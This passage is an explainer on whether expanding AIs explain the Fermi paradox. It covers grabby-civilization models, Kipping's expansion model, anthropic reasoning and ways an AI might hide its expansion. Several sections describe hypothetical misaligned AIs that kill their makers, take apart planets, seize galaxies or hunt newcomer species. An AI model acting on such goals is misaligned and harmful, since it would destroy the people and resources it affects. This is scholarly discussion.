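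With all three parameters set, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Most of these galaxies are tiny, and the average is about 100 million stars per galaxy. At the galaxy density they use, the civilizations' domains would be about 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years apart.

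The number of domains we should see depends almost entirely on how fast they expand. By Olson's formula, when 45% of the universe is full, we should see about four domains if they expand at half the speed of light, 0.8 at three-quarters and 0.02 at 99%. Hanson and colleagues' simulations show the same trend. At half the speed of light with n = 6, at least three-quarters of new grabby civilizations can already see another's domain, spanning at least 15 times the Moon's apparent width. At three-quarters of the speed of light with n = 12, at least a quarter see no other domain.

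Hanson and colleagues used the empty sky to choose the expansion speed, so it can't also count as a successful prediction. They also assume that we would have noticed a domain by now. That is reasonable if its builders hid most of the starlight, since ordinary surveys would find a huge region with too few galaxies. It is much less certain if the builders used a tenth of the light, because nobody has searched galaxies at those distances for waste heat. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes might be subtle. In that case the speed could be lower, and astronomers might find long circular arcs in the sky where domains meet.

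In the model, with n = 6 and expansion at nearly the speed of light, we should expect even one earlier species to have lived in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 species stay quiet for every one that becomes grabby. If one technological species in a hundred builds an AI that expands, the expected number of earlier species in our Galaxy is below 0.01. On this view, the Galaxy is quiet because no earlier species lived here to build an AI.

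### Were there any hard steps?

Carter's original argument began with the coincidence that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligent life typically evolved in much less time than a star's lifetime, we should have appeared long ago. Carter inferred that it typically takes far longer, so it appears late on the rare planets where it evolves at all. He first allowed for only one or two hard steps, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years. Later estimates that Earth has only 1 to 2 billion habitable years left fit a larger number of steps.

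*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation for why humans appeared near the end of Earth's habitable period. Conditions may not have been suitable for creatures like us any earlier. For instance, complex cells and animals may have evolved late because the early Earth lacked the oxygen to support them.

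The main evidence that a step is hard is that it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. They give three reasons why a fairly likely event might leave only one example:

- **Extinction** can erase the others. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned free-living cyanobacteria into permanent organs of photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early in Earth's history, nobody would know that it had happened twice.
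- **Competition** can stop latecomers. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to evolve the same chemistry.
- **A changed environment** can prevent a repeat. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and later organisms filled the air with it.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 840 million years apart on average, as the model predicts. But even spacing is weak support when people have chosen the list of steps partly with the model in mind, and the three alternatives show that a step can happen only once without being improbable.

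In 2021 Hanson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Their paper partly answers the later challenge from Mills and colleagues, because its model allows for long delays and easy steps alongside the hard ones. A delay shortens the time available but doesn't change the power law if some hard steps remain. Hanson and colleagues also find that humanity looks early even at low powers if planets around dim stars stay habitable for trillions of years. This reply fails if Mills and colleagues are right that no steps were hard. If each planet produces intelligent life soon after conditions allow, extra trillions of years add little, and humanity may not be early in a way that a deadline would need to explain.

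The light-lag argument would still hold without hard steps, because neither Olson's models nor Kipping's use them. Intelligent species would probably be more common, which would strengthen premise 1 and make the silence harder to explain. A smaller share of those species would have to produce an expander to keep the number of expanders as low as Olson's models require.

### Does it matter who is expanding?

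Neither model requires the expanders to be alive or to have goals their makers would accept. Olson suggests that expansion might result from competition among many agents or from one dominant agent with a use for more resources. He also describes an "accidental AI catastrophe", in which a self-improving AI with a crude goal finds no reason to stop at the edge of its home planet, solar system or galaxy. Hanson and colleagues define grabby civilizations by their behavior, call individual motives "mostly irrelevant", and expect expansion because lineages that spread outnumber those that don't. A single AI with no rivals would not face that competition, but it would still fit the model if it expanded for other reasons.

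An AI's goals could still affect its speed. Olson expects all expanders to travel at about the same speed because any advanced engineer should face the same practical limit, but an AI that worried about damage from dust or about losing control of its copies might choose to go slower, which would make it easier to see. A few slow AIs would not necessarily undermine the explanation, however. If expanders moving at 99% of the speed of light had filled half the universe, Olson's formulas imply that the expected number that started in the region whose light has reached us would be only about 0.7. If AIs moving at a tenth of the speed of light were equally common, we should expect to see about 0.7 of them, with a roughly even chance of seeing none. If they were ten times as common, the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a thousand.

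## What limits does our own existence set?

We know that no expansion front has reached Earth because we would not be here if an AI had taken the planet apart. This evidence is separate from the empty sky, since astronomers could overlook an AI that had taken over faint or distant galaxies.

Our survival and the empty sky are also evidence against different kinds of expanders. For any given starting date, fronts moving at 99% of the speed of light could have reached us from 97% of the volume whose light has reached us, compared with only 0.1% for fronts moving at 10% of the speed of light. Our survival therefore seems to count most against fast expanders, which an empty sky hardly rules out.

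### One expander per million galaxies

Kipping uses the generic "infection" model to calculate how common expanders could be before they filled the universe. No new observers arise in a captured galaxy, whether or not the capture leaves visible traces. The model has three parameters:

- **The spawn rate**, λ, is the average number of expanders that arise per galaxy per billion years. (Earlier, λ stood for an expected number of detections.)
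- **The speed**, u, is how fast their fronts move relative to the galaxies they pass.
- **The start time**, tₛ, is the earliest date at which an expander could arise.

A galaxy can produce an expander itself, or a front can arrive from another galaxy. The expected number of expanders that a galaxy has produced itself by today, t₀, is

X₁ = λ(t₀ − tₛ).

For fronts from elsewhere, Kipping first works out how far a front that set out at time t has come by now:

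r(t) = u ∫ dt′/a(t′),

where the integral runs from t to t₀ and a is the size of the universe compared with today. Galaxies were closer together in the past, so early fronts passed more of them per year, and dividing by a allows for this. An expander that arose at time t has reached us if it started within the distance r(t). If there are n galaxies per unit of volume, the expected number of such expanders is

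X₂ = (4π/3) n λ ∫ r(t)³ dt,

where the integral runs from tₛ to t₀. The chance that a galaxy is still untouched is then

e^(−X), with X = X₁ + X₂.

Captured galaxies send out fronts of their own, but these can't overtake the original front, so the formula doesn't need to count them.

Kipping's main start time is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. This assumes that rocky planets formed almost immediately. A more cautious start time of 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang allows 2.8 billion years for the first planets to form. Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old, has five planets smaller than Earth.

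The table shows how rare expanders could be and still have filled half the universe by today.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Start (billion years after the Big Bang) | Galaxies per expander | Stars per expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 240,000 | 24 quadrillion |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1 million | 100 quadrillion |
| Almost 1 | 4.5 | 1 billion | 100 quintillion |

Nearly all the danger comes from other galaxies. In the second row, an average galaxy has had a one in a million chance of producing an expander itself, but the expected number of fronts from elsewhere is 0.69, about 700,000 times as large.

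Increasing the number of expanders to ten times the number in the table would also take the universe from half full to almost completely full. X would rise from 0.69 to 6.9, and 99.9% of galaxies would be occupied. Our uncertainty about how often technological species arise spans many factors of ten, so it would be a coincidence if the true rate fell in the narrow range where the universe is partly full.

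If each galaxy had produced one technological species, a universe less than half full would mean that fewer than one species in a million had released an expander moving at a tenth of the speed of light. For expanders moving at nearly the speed of light, the limit would be one in a billion. On the same assumption, the WISE survey's limit for complete takeovers was weaker, at one in 33,000. We could not have found ourselves in a galaxy that had not survived, so these limits are less informative about misaligned AI than they would be if someone had picked our galaxy in advance and then checked whether it survived.

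### Nobody lives where a front has passed

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because observers can exist only in some places and times. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives an everyday example of a similar bias. Suppose you often choose at random between two queues, one of which takes twice as long as the other. You will spend two-thirds of your waiting time in the slow queue. So whenever you notice you are waiting, you are probably in the slow one, even though you choose the fast one just as often.

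Expansion fronts could produce a much stronger bias. If they had filled 99.9% of the universe, every species that wondered about them would still live in the remaining 0.1%. Kipping points out that an infinite universe would always have some gaps, however common expanders were. We might therefore learn nothing about how much of the universe is full from finding ourselves in a gap.

Whether it does depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the choice is instead from all the observers who might have existed, in every possible universe.

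Imagine two universes that seem equally likely at first. Each has 1,000 galaxies, and each galaxy will produce one species like ours if nothing interferes. The empty universe has no expanding AI, so all 1,000 species arise. In the full universe, an AI from elsewhere takes 999 galaxies, so only one species arises.

**Under the SSA**, we compare the share of observers in each universe who find their galaxy untouched. The share is 100% in both the empty universe and the full one, because the full universe's only species lives in its only untouched galaxy. Our survival therefore leaves the odds even. But if AIs also count as observers and there is one in each captured galaxy, only one observer in 1,000 in the full universe finds their galaxy untouched. The probability of the full universe then falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Philosophers disagree about how to choose the reference class, the group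 from which we imagine ourselves being picked at random.

Under the SIA, we compare the number of observers in our position, which is 1,000 in the empty universe and one in the full universe. The probability of the full universe again falls to about 0.1%, whether or not AIs count as observers.

The SIA avoids the problem of the reference class, but it has a strange consequence. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many species like ours as another, the SIA makes it a trillion times more credible before any astronomical observations. This is called the presumptuous philosopher problem. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives an example using a close relative of the SIA. Someone who had spent a lifetime in a jail cell could conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets.

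Brewer and colleagues propose a third rule to avoid this. It multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance that you would be that person if you were picked at random from all observers. With M observers in the universe, the first chance is εM, where ε is the tiny probability that any given observer has your memories. The second is 1/M. The product is ε, whatever the number of observers.

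By this rule, our existence shows only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer. If there are a million suitable planets, our existence fits a one in 100,000 chance of observers on each planet almost as well as it fits certainty. If only species in untouched galaxies count as observers, our existence is evidence only against expanders so common that no such species would be left.

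In an analysis made for the business professor Ethan Mollick in October 2026, the AI model Claude estimated the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and nobody is on the way from another galaxy. The chance is 73% if we don't treat our existence as evidence, 54% if we reason as though we were picked at random from everyone in every civilization, and less than 1% if we assume that universes with more civilizations like ours are more likely to be real.

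### The universe with the most observers

In the example with 1,000 galaxies, the empty and full universes began with the same number of planets that could produce species like ours. Kipping drops this assumption. Technological species build the expanders, so a universe with few expanders may also have few species. If species and expanders become more common in proportion, the number of observers today is proportional to

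λe^(−kλ),

where k depends on the speed, the start time and today's date but not on λ. The factor λ stands for how often species arise, and e^(−kλ) is the share of the universe where they still can. The product is greatest when kλ = 1. The share of the universe that is full is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

| Share of the universe that is full | Number of observers (maximum = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
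| 10% | 26 |
| 50% | 94 |
| 63% | 100 |
| 90% | 63 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

This peak is very broad. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, starts with equal probability for every order of magnitude of the rate at which expanders appear. If we then apply Kipping's weighting, every filled share of the universe from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The universe would be half full on average, but we couldn't predict much more than that.

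Even so, the chance that more than 99.9% of the universe is full would be only 0.1%, which restores a limit. Someone who accepted the SIA, Olson's starting point and Kipping's main start time could therefore be 99.9% confident that fewer than one galaxy in 100,000 had produced an expander moving at a tenth of the speed of light. For expanders moving at nearly the speed of light, the limit would be one galaxy in 100 million.

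Olson also calculates the chance that at least one expander should, in principle, be visible from Earth. If expanders move at a fraction v of the speed of light, this chance is 1 − v³, which is also the share of the volume reached by their light that their fronts have not yet reached.

The SIA also affects how fast we should expect expanders to be. Slow expanders leave more room for species like ours, so Olson and Ord divide the initial probability of each speed v by v³ in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*. Someone undecided between 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% sure of the lower speed. Olson and Ord treat this as a testable prediction, which implies, for example, that Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a spacecraft to another star at 20% of the speed of light, should run into unexpected difficulties.

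But slow expanders should also be easy to see. If a perfect survey found none, the shift toward low speeds would disappear. By Olson and Ord's formula, even a survey that could detect only a tenth of the visible expanders would reduce the 99.9% to 88% if it found none.

Kipping cautions that the weighting behind the 63% figure is a heuristic, depends on the assumed link between species and expanders, and takes today's date as given. A fuller calculation would count every moment of every observer's life, including future ones, and account for stars dying and fewer new ones forming. Kipping roughly estimates that, in a universe where matter controls the expansion, making expanders four times as common would halve the time until the universe was half full but still roughly double the number of observer moments. This favors universes that produce many species and then fill up quickly. Kipping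 also stresses that there is no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning.

Kipping nevertheless thinks the SIA gives some support to the existence of expanders. If there were none, the SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, which is hard to reconcile with the Great Silence. Expanders would explain why there are fewer observers than that. Kipping compares this with Steven Weinberg's successful prediction of the cosmological constant in 1987, which also relied on the conditions that observers need. However, Kipping acknowledges that something else could keep the number of observers down. A crowded universe might also look empty because its species never spread.

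### Is the filter still ahead of us?

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) argues that, under the SIA, the Great Filter probably lies ahead of us. Hanson explains the argument in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds, each containing three planets. In each world, only one planet gets through the filter.

| Where the filter acts | Planets that reach our stage |
|---|---|
| Before life | 1 |
| Before intelligence | 1 |
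| Before expansion into space | 3 |

If each of the three worlds starts with a probability of one-third, the SIA raises the probability of a late filter to 60%, because three of the five planets that reach our stage are in the world with the late filter. With 1,000 planets in each world and a filter that still lets only one through, that probability would be 99.8%.

Hanson had accepted the SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, an older argument for pessimism. Suppose either 200 billion or 20 trillion people will ever live. Under the SSA, our early place in the order of births is 100 times more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 20 trillion. The SIA makes the larger total 100 times more credible to begin with, which exactly cancels this effect.

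Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* why the self-indication assumption (SIA) doesn't cancel her filter argument. The possible worlds in the doomsday argument differ in how many people live after us, while those in the filter argument also differ in how many species are at our stage now. A late filter means more species in our position, so the SIA strengthens the case for a late filter. Hanson called Grace's result very bad news and drastically raised his estimate of the danger to humanity.

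*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace, 2010) compared three rules for reasoning from our own existence. All three could raise the estimated risk of human extinction, but under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) the result depended on the details of the model.

Olson and Ord find a similar effect in their model of expanding civilizations. They take q, the fraction of species at our stage that go on to expand, and divide the initial probability of each value of q by q. Someone who starts out thinking q is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5% should become 99% sure of the lower figure. An empty sky doesn't change this result, even if the survey is perfect. Only humanity's own successful expansion would reverse it.

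Species might survive and choose to stay at home, so a low q doesn't necessarily mean extinction. But Olson and Ord show that if every species faces several independent obstacles, the SIA makes each obstacle look more serious, including the deadly ones. A misaligned AI that killed its makers and then expanded would not keep q low.

*SIA won't doom you* argues that Grace's original argument fails because it ignores time. We know roughly how old our Galaxy is, and the strength of any filter depends on how long species have had to get through it. For instance, if many species were reaching our stage at about the same time as us, the sky could be empty because none had yet had time to spread. Grace's argument also assumes that the worlds it compares are the same size. In Hanson's example, a world with an early filter and nine planets would have as many species like ours as a world with a late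 filter and three planets, if each filter let one planet in three through.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a stranger objection. An advanced civilization might simulate people like us, and the SIA favors worlds with many people who have our experiences, simulated or not. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilization controlling our supercluster could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. At most about 10¹² people will have lived on Earth before any expansion, and such a civilization could simulate that many in one second with a hundred-quadrillionth of its resources. The SIA would then favor worlds in which some civilizations got past the filter and ran simulations, and we would probably be in one of the simulations.

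### Expanders that have yet to arrive

Cook extends Hanson and colleagues' model of grabby civilizations to ask whether expanders will ever appear in the region our descendants could reach. Cook runs the calculation twice, once given that we see no expanders and once given only that we don't live inside the territory of one.

Under the SIA, Cook is almost certain that expanders will appear in that region, which agrees with Lukas Finnveden's 2019 finding. In one simulated universe that fits our situation especially well, expanders occupy 22% of space and move at 80% of the speed of light, and about 2.5% of species like ours become expanders. The first would probably become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in 20 million.

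Under the SSA, Cook is about 85% confident that no expanders will appear in the region we could reach. The table gives the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no expanders. Each of its three columns is based on a different guess about how many unlikely steps evolution requires.

| Rule | Few steps | Middle estimate | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
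| SSA, counting only species that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting observers in expanders' territory too | 68% | 89% | 95% |

The choice of rule affects the result far more than the initial guess does. The SSA result would reverse if we learned that planets around red dwarfs could support advanced life, because Hanson and colleagues' argument from how early humanity appeared would then apply. Cook identifies the SSA as the rule behind that argument, but could not reproduce the argument's conclusion from a wider range of starting assumptions.

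Cook prefers to ask how we should act instead of what we should believe. If the universe contains many exact copies of us, they will all make the same decision we do, so our decision matters more. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should then act as if expanders are almost certainly coming, as Finnveden also found. Someone who cares about average well-being should usually act as if none are coming.

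Cook's and Grace's SIA results seem to conflict, since Cook expects many expanders and Grace expects very few species to expand. They differ partly because Cook assumes that at least one species in 100 becomes an expander. If so, species like ours can't be very common, or their expanders would already have filled the universe. If the share could be as low as one in a billion, the SIA would favor a universe where species like ours are very common but almost none expand.

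## Could an expanding AI stay hidden?

An AI could spread through a galaxy and still escape every search described so far if it ran its machines very cold, used very little energy or took care to hide. Its expansion would leave no detectable traces, so Premise 4 would be false. But this would explain the silence only if nearly every expanding AI stayed hidden, and the reasons for staying at home face the same difficulty. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) raises it for all explanations of this kind.

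### Running cold

Computing has a minimum cost in energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Erasing it leaves only one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat E adds entropy E/T to surroundings at temperature T, so erasing a bit must release at least

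E = kT ln 2

of heat. This Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K but only 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 10 K, so a joule pays for 30 times as many erasures at the lower temperature.

A computer could in principle avoid part of this heat by computing reversibly, which means running only steps that can be undone and never erasing anything. But it would still have to erase bits to clear memory for new data and to correct errors, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A perfect refrigerator could keep a computer at 10 K in surroundings at 300 K, but the work this took would bring the heat released per bit back up to the 300 K figure. To save energy, an AI would have to move its computers somewhere cold.

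Garrett works out what this might look like around a star and calls it a Slysh halo, after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that builders seeking efficiency would favor low temperatures. The halo is a sparse swarm of thin sheets at 5 to 28 K, which collect starlight on one side and give off heat from both. Starlight is weak that far from the star, which also keeps the sheets cold, so they radiate little heat per square meter. As a result, a sheet just large enough to radiate its heat is also large enough to collect the power it needs, at any distance.

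The total surface has to be enormous, however. To get rid of power P at temperature T, two-sided sheets need an area of

A = P / 2σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴),

where T₀ is the 2.7 K of the background radiation and σ is the constant from the earlier formulas for radiated heat. The table shows where a halo would reach each temperature around the Sun and around a red dwarf with 0.15% of the Sun's output.

| Temperature | Distance from the Sun (Earth to Sun = 1) | Distance from the red dwarf | Surface needed per watt |
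|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.001 square meters |
| 28 K | 100 | 4 | 14 square meters |
| 12 K | 540 | 21 | 430 square meters |
| 5 K | 3,100 | 120 | 15,000 square meters |

Cooling a machine from 300 K to 10 K lets it do 30 times as much computation per joule, but it then needs about 810,000 times as much surface to radiate the same power. Garrett concludes that cold structures are large, not faint. For the same power, they give off as much heat as warm ones, but at longer wavelengths.

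A Slysh halo would be brightest in far-infrared or submillimeter light, at wavelengths of up to about a millimeter. If a Sun-like star 33 light-years away had a 15 K halo using 10²¹ watts, about one part in 400,000 of the star's output, the star would look normal in visible light. At 0.85 millimeters, though, the halo would be about 100 times as bright as the star. Cold dust also glows at these wavelengths, but its light fades faster toward longer wavelengths than a solid sheet's would, because dust grains radiate poorly at wavelengths much longer than the grains themselves. Natural cold clouds also contain carbon monoxide, and a dusty background galaxy would not move across the sky with the star.

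Astronomers may already have the data to find such halos. Garrett estimates that three surveys of dust around several hundred nearby stars could in principle reveal halos using about 10²⁰ watts, one four-millionth of the Sun's output. Nobody has yet published this analysis, and it may be less sensitive to the coldest halos. Two of the surveys observed at wavelengths of 0.1 and 0.16 millimeters, where a halo at 12 K is faint, and the third concentrated on stars already suspected of having dust.

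Complete swarms should be easier to detect. In uncrowded parts of the sky, the Planck satellite should have recorded any 10 K swarm around a Sun-like star within about 8,000 light-years. But its catalogs also list many cold natural clouds, and nobody has searched the catalogs for swarms around individual stars, as Lacki did for whole galaxies.

A cold halo might also outlast the AI that built it. A halo at 12 K that was just bright enough to detect from 33 light-years would weigh about a fifth as much as Ceres, the largest asteroid, and would cover only about two ten-millionths of the sky as seen from its star. An average sheet in such a halo around a Sun-like star would go about 10 billion years before hitting another, according to Lacki's formula for collisions in an abandoned swarm. Passing stars and small impacts might destroy the sheets sooner.

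### Is energy or mass scarcer?

*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright 2023) finds that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot structure. For sheets of a given thickness, mass grows with area, and the area needed at temperature T grows as T⁻⁴. Computing grows only as 1/T, and therefore as the fourth root of the mass, so twice as much computing takes 16 times as much material. Wright also finds little or no advantage in a "Matrioshka brain", Robert Bradbury's design for nested shells that each run on the waste heat of the shell inside.

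Sheets that used all the Sun's light at 300 K would weigh about as much as the asteroid belt, assuming 5 grams per square meter, roughly the weight of today's solar sails. At 12 K they would weigh 40% as much as Jupiter and do only about 25 times as much computing. Garrett accepts Wright's scaling but thinks a long-lived builder might run short of energy before mass. An AI with an endless task might first surround a star with a hot swarm, then move its machines outward, where they would run colder, as it mined more material.

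The heat would escape in either case. The infrared searches were sensitive to most of the likely temperatures of hot swarms, but the search for cold swarms around stars has hardly begun. A swarm's temperature doesn't affect how much starlight it blocks, however. An AI that used most of the light of the stars around us would have to intercept it, and we can see those stars shining. So running cold could hide an AI that took a small share of the light from nearby stars, or one in a galaxy so distant that we couldn't tell whether light was missing.

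### Waiting for a colder universe

The background radiation cools as the universe expands, so an AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. They calculate that the background will settle at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of Earth alone, converted into energy, would support more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now. Quantum effects might make waiting pointless once the background reaches 10⁻⁸ K, in about 270 billion years, but waiting until then would still multiply the computing by about 300 million.

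This plan might suit an AI that was calculating the digits of pi and didn't care when it got them. It would quickly claim as much matter as possible, then leave its machines dormant. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that even a somewhat impatient machine could accept the delay, because it could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant. That works only if the machine cares about how long the delay feels rather than how long it actually lasts.

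While the AI was dormant, the stars would use up some of its resources. A star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so letting it shine wastes little if the AI can later convert the remaining mass into energy. But an AI that could get energy only from fusion would be losing its main fuel, so it would have a reason to put the stars out or surround them, and we would notice if it did.

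Even an AI that could convert any matter into energy might want to stop very massive stars from collapsing into black holes, which locks away about 2.5% of the matter that goes into stars. Sandberg and colleagues expect that preventing this would leave galaxies with fewer bright blue stars and fewer bursts of star formation. Astronomers see plenty of both, so any AI dormant in those galaxies must accept the loss.

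Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that an AI has no reason to wait while it still has other resources to use. A computer doesn't have to release its entropy into the background radiation, because it can put the entropy into any object under its control that isn't already as disordered as possible, and the universe is full of such objects. For example, an AI with two tanks of gas at different temperatures can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, use the engine's work to erase bits, and put the entropy from the erasures into the colder tank. The number of bits it can erase before the tanks reach the same temperature depends only on the tanks, so waiting a trillion years wouldn't increase it.

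Waiting helps only once everything the AI owns has reached a single temperature, T_R, and the background, at a lower temperature T, is the only cold thing left. An object with heat capacity C then allows

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures. If the object is at 10 K, waiting for the background to cool from 1 K to 0.1 K increases N about 14 times.

Bennett and colleagues add that the AI could put off even this stage by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and using it as another tank. Each container takes matter to build, so the cooling of the universe gives the AI an extra reason to seize as much matter as it can, including matter that has no other use. They acknowledge that their model leaves out some effects of an expanding universe, and that under a more realistic model the AI might have no incentive to wait, even at the end.

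If they are right, a sleeping AI would be wasting energy it could have used, because starlight is escaping into space and most of it will never come back. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible should therefore start now to collect the light or stop the stars from shining. Bennett and colleagues also suggest that an advanced civilization might store most of its matter as dark matter, which hardly interacts with anything, and convert it back when needed. Nobody knows whether this is possible.

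Sandberg and colleagues concede that their explanation could fail if even one civilization refused to wait. They suggest that an old civilization might force all others in its territory to keep quiet. But the simplest way to do that would be to prevent new civilizations from arising, so humanity's existence counts against this suggestion.

### Taking very little

Expansion might also be hard to see because the expander wants very little. Ivliev expects advanced civilizations to send out probes mainly as backups of their knowledge and living things, and perhaps to study nearby planets. These probes would be small, hibernate for long periods, rarely communicate and use only a small fraction of the material around them. Even with limits on copying, they would number between a million and a billion within a few million years.

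Such a network would be almost impossible to see from a distance. A billion machines using 100 kilowatts each would together use about five times as much power as humanity does, or about one part in 10²³ of the Milky Way's starlight. Hanson and colleagues' estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand depends on our being able to see them, so it would not apply to expanders this quiet.

But this behavior fits poorly with an AI that can always use more resources. A 100-kilowatt machine near a Sun-like star could increase its power almost 4 × 10²¹-fold by building a complete swarm around the star. An AI calculating the digits of pi would have no reason to stop at 100 kilowatts once it had a machine that could build more. Even an AI with a modest goal, like the one guarding its red car, might keep expanding.

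Ivliev doesn't attribute the whole silence to quiet expansion either, which would require all old civilizations and their probes to avoid using resources on a large scale and to stay below detection limits. Ivliev finds it simpler to suppose that no civilization capable of such expansion arose early enough and near enough to reach us.

### Can heat be hidden?

An AI might hide on purpose if it feared a more powerful one. Avoiding radio signals would be easy, but hiding heat would not. In theory, the beaming described earlier could carry off most of the energy a swarm collects, and up to 99.8% at 10 K. But Wright distinguishes a radio beacon, which sends useful energy out of the system, from a computer, which turns it into heat. An AI that beamed away nearly all its energy would stay dark but could do very little computing in the swarm. If it beamed the energy to computers somewhere else,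 they would give off the heat instead.

An AI could perhaps hide its heat from some observers, for instance by shielding the side of a swarm that faced Earth and radiating in other directions, though this would take more surface area. It would also have to decide in advance whom to hide from, because the light now reaching us from a star 5,000 light-years away left long before anyone on Earth had a telescope. Garrett mentions radiators that stay dark at the wavelengths astronomers use, but the heat would then have to come out at other wavelengths.

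Black holes might be better hiding places. Sandberg and colleagues note that the largest ones are far colder than the background radiation today and might be used to dump heat. Nobody outside could see what fell in. But the giant black hole at the center of our Galaxy is thousands of light-years from most stars, so an AI that used the whole Galaxy would have to send its heat that far.

The surest way to hide is therefore to use little energy. An AI that expanded to get more energy would have to leave most of it unused. It would also fall behind any rival that didn't hide, because the rival could use whole stars to power its probes and defenses.

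### Hunters

Civilizations might still all stay quiet out of fear. Ellery describes the "Dark Forest" hypothesis, which says that civilizations hide because a more advanced one might exterminate them. If two strangers meet only once and know nothing about each other, each may do better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. If they expect to meet repeatedly, they may do better by cooperating. Ellery also argues that self-replicating probes would have good reasons to trade fairly with any species they met.

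The scientist and novelist David Brin discussed a harsher possibility in 1983, in which self-replicating probes hunt down newcomers. Such probes could make silence very reliable, because they would soon destroy anyone who failed to hide. But they could act quickly only if they were near almost every star, so they would themselves be a hidden expansion. It would also be odd for an AI with probes everywhere to destroy newcomers and then leave their planets and stars unused. Taking those resources would gain it more and prevent new rivals from arising.

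It is also hard to explain why hunters would have spared Earth. The oxygen in our atmosphere has been a possible sign of life for more than 2 billion years. Light from Earth takes at most about 100,000 years to reach anywhere in the Galaxy, and a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light could get here within another million years. Hunters that targeted planets with oxygen would have had about 2,000 times as long as they needed to detect Earth and reach it.

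Hunters that waited for radio signals might not have had time to arrive. If a hunter is d light-years away and travels at a fraction v of the speed of light, it arrives

d(1 + 1/v)

years after we send our first strong signals. We have been sending them for about 90 years, so a hunter moving at a tenth of the speed of light could be here by now only if it started within about 8 light-years. Even at nearly the speed of light, it would have to have started within 45. Our survival is therefore poor evidence against distant hunters that listen for radio. It counts more heavily against hunters stationed near every star and against any already in the solar system.

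An observation selection effect weakens this evidence further, since we could not have found ourselves on a planet that hunters had destroyed long ago. But hunters that waited for radio signals before attacking would let potential rivals develop for billions of years. An AI that cared enough about its safety to hunt would probably prefer to act while its rivals were still microbes.

### Hidden machines in the solar system

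A hidden AI might have machines close to us, where we could look for them. Ellery considers what self-replicating probes would leave behind if they had stopped in our solar system to copy themselves. They could get metal from asteroids, but mining might leave little evidence. A machine that has to make all its own parts would benefit from recycling waste and repairing broken equipment. Its chemical processes could produce clays that also form naturally on asteroids. Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble, so signs of digging would be hard to recognize.

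Ellery expects the probes to build their factories on the Moon, where gravity makes material easier to handle. If each factory built two more every six months, one factory would become about 1.5 million in 6.5 years. At 2 megawatts each, they would need 3 terawatts, about equal to the world's electricity consumption.

Ellery proposes that they could get this power from reactors fueled with lunar thorium. The reactors would turn thorium-232 into uranium-233 and split it, leaving unusual ratios of neodymium-144 and barium-137 to the remaining thorium. Scientists discovered a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon in a similar way, by finding uranium with too little uranium-235. That reactor ran 1.8 billion years ago.

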